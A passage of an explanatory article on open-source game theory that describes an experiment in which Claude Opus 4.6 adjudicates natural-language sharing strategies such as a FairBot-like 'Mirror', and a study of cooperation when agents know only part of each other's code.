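Glass's experiment is closer to a one-shot game. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. In each round, one strategy either splits an amount of 60 equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and works out what the strategy dividing the amount would do. Glass ran all 81 ordered pairs of nine strategies, including each with itself.

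Mirror, the strategy with the highest score, is an informal FairBot that shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror met its own copy, both sharing and taking were consistent with its rule, and the model shared. All seven strategies whose decisions depended on the recipient shared with their own copies and took from the strategy that always takes. That strategy came last, and the one that always shares came second to last.

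Mirror's rule is circular, and the model may have resolved it by treating cooperation as the natural reading. Löb's theorem does not guarantee that choice, and a different model or wording might lead to another. The same model also made the decisions for every strategy, so both sides of a Mirror match were likely to resolve the rule the same way. Two agents with separate models would not have that assurance. The payoffs also favoured sharing. In Glass's measure of utility, the recipient of a share gains about five times what the giver loses, compared with twice in the prisoner's dilemma used here.

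In practice, agents will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information about the opponent increased both how much cooperation was possible in equilibrium and how much emerged when successful programs spread. The experiments used formally defined programs, so they don't establish how accurately a language model would have to read its opponent for cooperation to last.
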